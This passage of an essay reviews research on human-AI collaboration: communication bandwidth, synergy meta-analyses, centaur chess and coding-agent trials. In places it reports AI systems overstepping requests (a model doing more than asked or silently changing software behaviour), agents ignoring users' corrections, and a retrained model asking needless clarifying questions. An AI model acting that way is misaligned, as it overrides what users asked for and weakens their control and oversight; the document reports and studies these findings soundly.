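People reveal information without deciding to. A typist's pauses don't affect the result of the copying task, but if she is writing a contract with an AI, a pause before the word "exclusive" may show that she has doubts about the clause. Her gaze and tone of voice could give similar clues. The figure of 10 bits per second includes only information that changes the task's result, so it isn't an upper limit on what an AI could learn by watching her.

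But these signals are hard to interpret. She may have paused because somebody walked past. The signals also add to her control only if she can accept or reject the AI's interpretation of them. An AI that silently rewrites the clause because she hesitated has used information about her without letting her decide. If it asks whether the clause worries her, she can decide, but her answer has to go through the slow, deliberate channel again.

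The timing of a message matters as well as its size. If an agent starts an hour's work on the wrong file, saying "no, the other file" after two minutes saves the user 58 minutes, but saying it at the end saves her nothing. This benefit comes from low latency and needs very little bandwidth. It also depends on her noticing the mistake early, so she has to be watching the right part of the work.

Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a lot when both speakers share a language, a history and an object of attention. For example, if the user and the AI both know that only two files are in question, "the other file" only has to convey one bit. If there are 1,000 files and no shared history, the user has to convey about 10 bits to identify the right one.

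Clark and Brennan's 1991 chapter, which Thinking Machines cites, describes how people build this common ground by checking, as they talk, that they have understood each other. They called this process grounding. For example, the AI might ask "the March draft?" and the user might answer "yes". Each check conveys only a bit or two of information but requires a round trip. Five checks take a few seconds in conversation and could take days by email. So grounding is a good reason to make a two-way channel faster, and a weaker reason to make it carry more information per second.

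A single fact can also change a whole plan. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes an AI that predicts what resources an emergency patient will need from her health data. The staff know that she doesn't speak the local language and will need extra help, which the system can't easily find out. They could tell it in one short sentence, typed or spoken. The system's designers have to give them a way to enter that sentence and make sure it affects the plan.

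### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into text or commands, and some also send signals back to the brain. Elon Musk has described the purpose of Neuralink, his implant company, in much the same terms as premise 2. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They think people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express because they could think any of many thoughts in the next second, though they can think only one at a time. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone.

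The implants Zheng and Meister cite are slower than that. One from 2021 decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. A speech implant from 2023 reached 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second at one bit per character. That is slightly faster than the average typist and would be an enormous gain for someone who can't speak or move, but it is much slower than ordinary speech at 160 words a minute. These figures are several years old, so newer implants may be faster.

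Interfaces that don't use implanted electrodes can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that one of them, Brainfingers, reached 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second when people used it to point at targets, less than a tenth of the mouse's rate. Pointing and typing rates are calculated differently, so only the comparison with the mouse is reliable.

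Better hardware should raise these numbers, but Jiang expects each improvement to add less than the last. He distinguishes between the signals an interface can record, the brain states a computer can decode from them, and what the person is willing to confirm as her own message. More electrodes help with recording and decoding. But a speech implant might also pick up words that the person is reading silently or has decided not to say. The more the system can decode, the more she has to approve or reject, and she can only do that at the pace of deliberate choice. Jiang's argument is theoretical, and his paper reports no new measurements.

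In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle replies to Zheng and Meister on behalf of the field. He works at the implant company Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Angle accepts that behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits per second but denies that this makes rich interfaces pointless. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into one hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the other when it shows a dog. Each throw expresses only one bit. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss what makes the game fun.

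Angle also argues that when an AI copilot takes over most of a person's movements, she loses the sense that she controls her own actions. He is right that people care about feeling in control, and that is a good reason to build better prosthetics. But someone can feel in control while the AI makes all the important choices.

### A formal limit on influence

Information theory gives a precise account of what the channel limits. Let J be the judgment a person brings to the work, M the messages she sends, O the outcome, and K what the AI already knows. The mutual information between two things, written I, is the number of bits that one of them reveals about the other on average. So I(J;M|K) is how much her messages reveal about her judgment to someone who already knows K. I(J;O|K) is how much of her judgment the outcome reflects, beyond what K already contained. If she can affect the outcome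 only through her messages, then:

I(J;O|K) ≤ I(J;M|K)

To see why, imagine an observer who knows K and wants to work out her judgment. Once he has read her messages, he learns nothing more about it from the outcome, because her judgment affected the outcome only through those messages. So he learns exactly as much from the messages alone as from the messages and the outcome together. Extra evidence can't reduce what he knows on average, so he also learns at least as much from both together as from the outcome alone. The outcome therefore can't reflect more of her judgment than her messages conveyed.

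Every channel also has a maximum rate, which Claude Shannon called its capacity. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives the formula for it. At 10 bits per second, an hour of uninterrupted messages could carry at most 36,000 bits, while a yes-or-no approval at the end of the hour carries at most one. A live channel therefore sets a much higher limit on a person's influence.

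But it doesn't guarantee her any influence. Suppose an AI has drafted two plans, and nothing in K suggests which one the manager prefers. She names her choice, which takes one bit. Her channel is equally wide whatever the AI does with that bit. If the AI always follows her choice, the outcome reflects the full bit. If it follows her nine times out of ten and picks the other plan the rest of the time, the outcome reflects about half a bit. If it ignores her, the outcome reflects none of her judgment.

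Bits also say nothing about importance, since a one-bit "no" can end a project.

The inequality covers only influence beyond what the AI already knows. As the AI learns more about the manager, it learns less from her messages, even if she talks as much as before. I(J;M|K) could be close to zero because the AI is faithfully following instructions she gave last week, in which case she is still getting what she wants. It could also be close to zero because her employer has trained the AI on recordings of her work and no longer listens to her. To tell the two cases apart, one has to ask whether the outcome would change if she changed her mind. The inequality also takes J as her judgment before the AI has had any chance to influence it.

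### Choosing goals instead of details

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described a related limit, the law of requisite variety. A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are problems that call for different responses. Someone with two buttons can't deal properly with ten kinds of emergency if each needs its own response. Similarly, a person who makes a few choices a second can't give a separate answer to each of the thousands of choices a fast AI may face.

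A person can get round the limit on how much she can tell a machine by choosing goals and leaving the details to it, provided the machine has enough responses of its own. Schrills and Franke use the example of an industrial oven. A technician can watch the thermometer and adjust the dials and vents all day, or an automatic controller can compare the temperature with a target and make the adjustments itself. Picking the target from 64 settings takes 6 bits, and the controller may then make thousands of corrections without another message.

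People already control their own bodies in much this way. Jiang describes a skilled player who decides which face of a Rubik's cube to turn, while practised movements and touch guide the fingers. A slow stream of decisions can direct fast, complicated behaviour if whatever carries out that behaviour reliably serves the person's goal. Schrills and Franke's model includes a similar condition, that the person's priorities and the machine's objectives can differ but shouldn't contradict each other on key aims. They offer the model as a framework for design and haven't yet tested it.

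The hospital manager could direct her rota in the same way. She can state a rule such as "at least two senior nurses every night" in a few seconds, and that one rule excludes a huge number of possible rotas. But her rules cover only the problems she thought of. If she asks for less overtime and forgets to rule out closing a ward at weekends, the system may close one and still meet every goal she set. She could read one line about the closure and reject it within seconds, but only if the system picks it out from hundreds of minor changes.

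## When do people and AI do better together than either alone?

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly by herself, an AI gets 80 right, and the two together get 76. That is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI would have done better without her. For an employer who cares only about accuracy, it matters whether the better joint performance in Premise 3 means synergy.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

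The standard reference on this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper puts their different measures on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A positive g means the combination did better.

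| People and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

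On average, people working with AI in these experiments did better than people alone, but not better than the stronger of the two alone. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved deciding, or choosing from a fixed set of options. There was a gain from working together on creating tasks, which involve producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creating, too few to rule out that this gain was chance, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI does well, so the two can divide the work. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the last word.

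The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. One experiment in the collection gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When they classified pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Malone's explanation, quoted by MIT Sloan, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

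The results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, which may be where working together matters most. Most of the experiments used older AI systems that classify or predict, rather than the generative models people now work with.

### Has generative AI changed the result?

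In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. On 26 October they reported 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second result is disappointing because in 2024 they had named generative AI for creative tasks as a promising place to look for synergy.

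But it rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also accepted only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models tested are probably well behind those of late 2026.

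Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task showed more augmentation and synergy than the others. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. The new result is more encouraging but still exploratory, because the experiments that divided the task may have differed from the rest in other ways.

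In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) gave 667 people reasoning problems to solve with and without AI. People did better with AI than alone, by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Riedl and Weidmann report "significant synergy", which appears to contradict the negative result. But these gains are over people working alone, so they are augmentation in the sense used here and agree with both meta-analyses.

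Their more original finding is that skill at working with AI is separate from skill at solving problems alone. People who were good at inferring what others know and think (theory of mind) did better with the AI but not without it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites another result from the same study that does suggest synergy: people with AI improved on problems that neither the person nor the AI could solve alone. It also notes that comparing people with and without AI can't show whether the person and the AI contributed different things or the AI replaced the person's effort.

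A few other experiments make the comparison needed to test for synergy. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to guess a hidden word and could see how close in meaning each guess was, along with the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people and AI beat both all-human and all-AI groups. But Brodeur et al. (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research*, didn't find even augmentation when teams assessed research papers.

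Some researchers think such experiments underestimate what people could do with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people have to learn when to rely on an AI and when to rely on themselves. It re-examines the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis to see which gave participants feedback or practice trials. Someone who never finds out whether the AI was right has little chance to learn when to trust it.

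### The arithmetic of disagreement

A simple calculation shows why synergy is so hard to reach when the AI is the stronger party. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and an AI 80 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the other. Out of 100 questions, on average:

- both are right on 56;
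- only the AI is right on 24;
- only the person is right on 14;
- both are wrong on 6.

The person and the AI disagree on 38 questions, and the pair's score depends on whose answer she accepts for those. If she always chose correctly, they would score 94 per cent. If she always sided with the AI, they would score 80 per cent, the same as the AI alone. If she chose at random, they would score 75 per cent on average, from the 56 questions they both get right plus half of the 38. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent.

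In general, if the person's accuracy is p and the AI's is a, the share of disagreements she has to get right to beat the AI is:

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

The table shows how this changes as the AI improves and the person stays at 70 per cent.

| AI alone | Perfect choice | Coin toss | Disagreements she must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 70% | over 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 75% | over 63% |
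| 90% | 97% | 80% | over 79% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 82.5% | over 89% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 84.5% | over 98% |

A better AI therefore makes synergy harder to reach and less valuable. If the AI is 80 per cent accurate alone, perfect choice would add 14 percentage points. If it is 95 per cent accurate, perfect choice would add only 3.5. That small gain may still matter a lot if the remaining errors are very serious. According to the 2024 meta-analysis, a hospital might sensibly keep a person who lowers average accuracy a little but catches rare, disastrous mistakes.

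Compared with always siding with the AI, each correct override gains the pair an answer and each wrong one loses an answer. For the pair to beat the AI alone, the person's overrides therefore have to be right more than half the time. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general form of this condition, which they call Human Correction, without assuming independent errors. If the AI is more accurate than the person and the pair keeps every answer on which the two agree, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy.

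Getting half of one's overrides right becomes much harder as the AI improves. When the person in the example disagrees with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, she is right in 37 per cent of cases. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, that falls to 11 per cent. She should therefore accept the AI's answer, however confident she feels, unless something about the particular case shows that it is wrong.

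Combining answers helps less when people and AI make the same mistakes. Both may struggle with the same blurred scan, or the person may have seen the AI's answer before forming her own. Suppose their accuracies are still 70 and 80 per cent, but they are both wrong on 15 of 100 questions instead of 6. She is then right on only 5 of the questions the AI gets wrong. Even if she always chose correctly between their answers, she would score 85 per cent instead of 94, and to beat the AI she would have to get more than 75 per cent of the disagreements right.

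Private knowledge helps a person who works with an AI because it tells them which of its answers to override. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Suppose a nurse works with an AI that is right in 95 cases out of 100, and in two of the other five she knows a fact about the patient that reveals the mistake. If she overrides the AI only in those two cases, they get 97 right together, whether she would have scored 70 per cent alone or 50. As models improve, facts that only she has can keep improving the result, even though her general competence adds less.

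### How well do people choose?

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the same calculation can be run backwards on the two experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis to estimate how often people chose correctly when they and the AI disagreed. People judging hotel reviews chose correctly in about 60 per cent of disagreements, but needed 69 per cent to beat the AI alone. In the bird experiment, people working alone scored higher than the AI. With its help, they chose correctly in about 86 per cent of disagreements and needed 61 per cent to beat their own score.

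Campagner and colleagues also applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. By the published counts, the radiologists' first answers differed from the AI's 507 times, and their final answers were right in 248 of those cases, or 49 per cent. They needed 56 per cent for the combination to be more accurate than either alone. In another, 21 endoscopists looked for bowel lesions in video clips with a real AI that was slightly less accurate than they were. Their final answers were right in 69 per cent of disagreements, above the 58 per cent needed, so the combination was more accurate than either alone.

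Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, while in the other four the AI was more accurate. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern, but the seven studies were not designed to test it and most of them used simulated AI.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that the clinicians corrected the AI often and in the wrong cases. In all four studies, the clinicians stuck to their first answer in most disagreements (68 to 87 per cent, depending on the study), and more than half of those answers were wrong.

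Deferring more would have improved their results, but it also has a drawback. *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 review by the US National Academies, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. So as a system improves, people may get less practice at spotting its errors, even as those errors become harder to spot.

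### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of what happens to a human partner as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess engine (a program that analyses positions and suggests moves) during the game but chooses the final move. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game, and they drew 3–3. No engine played unaided, so the match couldn't show whether a person and an engine together do better than an engine alone.

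Freestyle chess tournaments, which began online in the mid-2000s, were a better test because people could enter in any combination with computers. Grandmasters with engines entered the big 2005 event, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, two American amateurs who were very good with chess software. Skill at using the machine mattered more than skill at chess, and Riedl and Weidmann later found something similar with reasoning problems.

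*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that from 2005 to 2008, teams of people and chess engines, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best engines alone. The engines already played better than any human. Centaur players said they had learned where they were stronger than their engine and where it was stronger. So a person can add something to a much stronger partner if she knows which decisions to take over.

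Human-engine teams, or centaurs, didn't keep their advantage over engines alone. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur third. This was only one event, but correspondence chess suggests the same. Its players may use engines freely and think about a move for days. In the final of the 28th world championship, they drew 87 per cent of the games. According to The Washington Times (2016), the new champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, told an interviewer that success depended on giving the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did.

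Six years later, ordinary wins had almost disappeared. Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from those, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in the other 120 games.

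Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives an example of what he used to contribute. The engines of the time recommended castling, which kept him a pawn ahead, but he saw that the resulting endgame was a certain draw. He found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to find. He says that newer engines based on neural networks have changed everything, and that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov. Forcing a single pawn forward took him 37 moves, and the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, long enough for the rules to allow a draw. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

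The people may still have contributed something despite the draws, because if good play by both sides leads to a draw, a small human improvement won't show up in the score. A fair test would enter an unaided engine with the same hardware and thinking time as the human players. Hardware alone can affect results. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards says Russian players finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Olympiad because sanctions cut them off from powerful computers. On present evidence, a human partner probably adds little or nothing to a current engine's choice of moves in ordinary positions.

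*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that as engines improve, people can move from judging positions to directing increasingly independent machines. Machines may take over that directing work too. Shoresh built a simulated team from a strong engine and a program trained to play like a person, and found considerable potential for synergy between them. Something still had to choose which of the two to follow, and a neural network with no chess expertise learned to do this better than an expert.

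### Is chess a special case?

Thinking Machines exempts chess and mathematics from premise 1 because their goals are fixed and they involve no hidden knowledge. Yet people added something to chess engines' play for at least a decade, under the same rules and with the same visible board. They made up for weaknesses that better engines no longer had. The company's two reasons therefore explain why the human contribution could disappear, but they don't mean that there was never one.

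The same reasoning gives some support to the company's view of other work. A better engine can find Edwards's rook move for itself, but more computation won't give a hospital's AI a fact about a patient that nobody has recorded. Many of the experiments behind the pessimistic averages were more like chess. When the task was to classify birds, for example, the AI had the same picture as the people, and the picture contained everything needed. Those averages may therefore understate what people contribute in a shop or on a ward, where they know things the AI doesn't.

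Some of this knowledge may not stay private. An AI with enough sales data may learn what a shopkeeper knows about which products sell together, whereas a nurse will have new facts about patients every day that the AI doesn't yet have.

### Bandwidth or trust?

None of this research compares a wide channel with a narrow one while keeping everything else the same, so it can't test premise 3 directly. It does show that factors other than the channel often decide the result. The interface was identical for the hotel reviews and the birds, yet the combination scored four points below the better of the person and the AI on the reviews and nine points above it on the birds. Players in the word-guessing game achieved synergy while exchanging single words and scores. In the clinical studies, the problem was deciding whether to believe an answer that had already been received.

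Explanations come closest to testing bandwidth, at least from AI to person, because they add information to the AI's answer. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 update found more augmentation when the AI gave explanations but reports no such effect for synergy. An explanation helps a person choose only if it is more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues warn that explanations can simply persuade people to defer to the AI, and recommend showing where the AI is uncertain instead.

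There is better evidence about communication from the person to the model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from a standard AI test into conversations in which a person had to get the answer by chatting with a model. The model's accuracy on its own didn't predict how accurate the person and model would be together. Some of the difference between the two accuracies may come from what people failed to tell the model, and a better interface might recover part of it.

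A live channel should help most when a person has a fact that the AI needs. If the nurse mentions it before the AI answers, she doesn't have to catch the mistake afterwards, and the AI can use the fact in the rest of its plan. But she can't tell it everything she knows, so she has to guess what it is missing, and a faster connection won't do that for her. The people who did best with AI in Riedl and Weidmann's study were good at this kind of inference.

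## Does working live with an AI beat delegating to it?

The model card that Thinking Machines quotes against its rivals is Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes two ways people used the model for software engineering. Some gave it an objective, told it how to check its progress and came back later. Early testers said that for the first time they could leave a model alone on tasks lasting many hours. Other users worked "hands-on-keyboard", following along and responding as the model went. The benefits of working this way were less clear, and some people found the model too slow.

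An experiment could show whether the interface was at fault, as Thinking Machines believes, or whether people added little because the model could already do the work. The same people would use a much faster version of the same model that took in their corrections as it worked. If the interface was at fault, their hands-on results should match or beat the delegated ones. If they had little to add, they would wait less but the code would be no better. Anthropic reports no such experiment and calls the observations in this part of the card illustrative.

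Thinking Machines doesn't quote a passage on the card's next page that supports its case more strongly. The model's mistakes had become subtler and took longer to find. It sometimes did more than people asked, or changed how existing software behaved in ways that weren't obvious. Several engineers said the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to check its work and steer it. The model made this harder by writing tersely, as if readers shared its context. So people still had a job to do, and poor communication made it harder. But Anthropic also found that a prompt could change the model's writing style, which requires no new communication channel.

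### The same tasks with and without a person

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) directly compared delegating to an AI with working live with it, using models that are now old. The autonomous agent received one request and worked alone. The collaborative agent could also message the user, and both could edit a shared workspace at any time.

In the trial with real people, 99 participants produced 150 pieces of work with a collaborative agent running on GPT-4o, 50 for each of three tasks. They preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's for 86 per cent of travel plans, 74 per cent of data analyses and 66 per cent of related-work sections of research papers. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so these results can't show that people and AI together do better than either alone.

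The autonomous agent also had much less information. It received only the original request, whereas the collaborative agent could find out which cities the traveller wanted to visit. The trial shows that this extra information helps, but people may not need to provide it live. Someone who delegates can include her preferences in the request or answer a list of questions before the agent starts.

Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with a language model playing the user. They gave this simulated user information about each task that the agent lacked, and limited each attempt to 30 steps. In the better of their two collaborative designs, the agent first decided whether to act, send a message or wait. The table shows the results for travel planning, with scores from 0 to 1. The last column is the product of the first two results, so a missing plan counts as zero.

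| Model | Plans delivered (alone / with user) | Average score of delivered plans (alone / with user) | Average score of all attempts (alone / with user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% / 74% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98% / 85% | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% / 94% | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% / 71% | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.48 / 0.50 |

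Collaboration improved the finished plans but left more plans unfinished. Counting both effects, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much. Shao and colleagues trace the failures mainly to agents that ignored the user's messages. The real participants kept going until the work was done, so all 150 pieces were delivered. Their persistence took time, which the win rates don't measure.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing a full-duplex channel. Shao and colleagues hired 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts to use two versions of the same GPT-4o agent. One version was turn-based and locked the screen during the agent's turn, while the other let the person and the agent act at any time.

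In each group, 70 per cent preferred the version without turns. If people had no preference, a split as lopsided as the 28 to 12 across both groups would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. The quality of the work improved only slightly, with average scores rising from 0.81 to 0.84 for travel plans and from 0.79 to 0.81 for data analysis. These differences are probably too small to establish with groups of 20.

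Even the preference may have little to do with communication. The lock stopped people from doing their own work during the agent's turn, as well as from sending messages. In the larger trial, 21 to 32 per cent of people's actions were direct changes to the shared work. Some of the 28 may just have liked being able to edit the plan while the agent searched for flights.

### Better questions through the same text box

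Training can also make a model a better partner without changing the interface. Developers commonly reward chat models for each reply on its own, which favours answers that look complete over questions that would lead to better answers. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply for its likely effect on the whole conversation.

To estimate that effect, they had another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. They did this for each candidate reply and scored the conversations that followed:

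score = task success − length penalty + engagement

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A question earns nothing for task success at first, but it can earn a high reward if the user's answer leads to a better result two turns later.

In one example, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The retrained model asks about such choices first and then writes code that passes all the tests.

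Wu and colleagues report that task performance was 18.5 per cent higher on average than with the best alternative, the original model told to ask questions. The absolute gains were small, because the model had only 8 billion parameters and did badly at the harder tasks. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11 to at most 14 per cent, and the share of hard maths problems it answered correctly rose from 12.5 to at most 16.5 per cent.

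The researchers then asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three versions. Compared with the original model, the retrained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. The version that was only instructed to ask questions took longer than either, and one participant complained that it asked the same things "over and over".

All three versions used ordinary turn-based chat. In the simulated writing task, the retrained model wrote about a fifth less text per conversation than the original, yet the documents were slightly closer to the target. So joint performance rose while less information passed from the AI to the user, which makes it harder to blame the interface alone for poor collaboration. A model that produces useful questions would also help with delegation, because the user could answer them before an hour's work instead of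 during it.

The retrained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28 per cent of questions that were already clear, up from 10 per cent for the original model. On ambiguous questions, the rate rose from 16 to 53 per cent.

### METR's trials with programmers

Participants' ratings may be a poor guide to the results in either study. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

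The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. If experienced people can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up at all, the impressions of Anthropic's testers are weak evidence about which way of working produces more.

The trial compared working with AI to working without it, and didn't test different interface speeds. But the researchers also watched recordings of the developers' screens, which show how much time a faster AI could have saved directly. When developers could use AI, they spent 4 per cent of their time waiting for it. If that share held for every task, a job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 5 minutes of waiting. Instant answers would have cut the total to about 114 minutes, still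 longer than without AI.

This may understate the harm of waiting. Developers with AI also spent more time idle, perhaps because their attention wandered while it worked. The developers disagreed about whether waiting mattered, and Becker and colleagues list it among the factors whose effect is unclear.

The study found better evidence that the AI lacked local knowledge. Developers said it failed to use things they knew about a project but had never written down, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. These findings support premise 1 in a field where results are often easy to test.

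In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues delegated work on several of the same projects to autonomous agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents could often write the core of a solution, but they usually left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, a write-up of a talk by Becker (2025), reports that experienced contributors know these standards so well that the median submission in the trial needed no more coding after review.

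METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that in this trial AI cut those ten developers' time by 18 per cent and the newcomers' time by 4 per cent. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since both confidence intervals include increases of up to 9 per cent.

METR itself considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, for fear of having to do it by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is larger.

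Some developers started an agent and worked on something else until it finished, which made it hard to record how long each task took. A trial that times one task at a time can miss the main advantage of delegating, which is that the person is free to do other work.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the choice between working live and delegating might matter. It covers 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. A language model estimated that an experienced engineer without AI would have needed between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff spent on the same work. The person with the largest saving ran 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5.

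These multiples exaggerate the gain. Some of the work was barely worth doing and would never have been done by hand, and staff who estimated their own savings gave lower figures. We also can't tell from one unusual person whether running several agents caused the saving. But the pattern makes sense, and it counts against live work, because someone can brief three agents and check their results in turn but can't hold three conversations at once.

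None of these studies isolates bandwidth either. Shao and colleagues changed when people could act, Wu and colleagues changed how the model was trained, and METR changed whether people could use AI.

### Correcting an agent while it works

Several tools already fall between a live conversation and full delegation. Cursor's agent can search and edit files, run commands and ask the user for details, and the user can return to an earlier version if she dislikes a change. Shao and colleagues describe CowPilot, a research system for browsing the web that lets the user pause the agent at each step, reject its proposal or take a different step herself.

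Such tools don't necessarily respond to corrections. Zhang reported that the coding agent Open Code changed course when redirected mid-task, while Claude Code "just doesn't listen to me." This is one user's impression, with no measurements, and both products may have changed since. It is consistent with failures in Collaborative Gym, where users could send messages at any time but agents often ignored them.

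A coding agent can accept corrections without a full-duplex model. It works in steps, such as reading a file or running a test, and the software running it can pass on new messages between steps. Collaborative Gym does roughly this, notifying the agent when the user writes to it or changes the shared work. If a step takes 30 seconds, a correction arrives at most 30 seconds late, so checking for input five times a second, as TML-Interaction-Small does, would save less than a minute per correction. A 30-second delay would ruin a spoken conversation but makes little difference to an hour's work.

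Acting on a user's message is harder for an agent than receiving it. Suppose an agent has spent 20 minutes building a sales report using last year's prices, and the user tells it to use this year's. The agent has to work out which calculations depend on the old prices, redo those and leave the rest alone. If it only adds the message to its list of instructions, the report may mix the two years. Making the correction properly depends on the model's ability and on good records of its work, which a faster connection doesn't improve.

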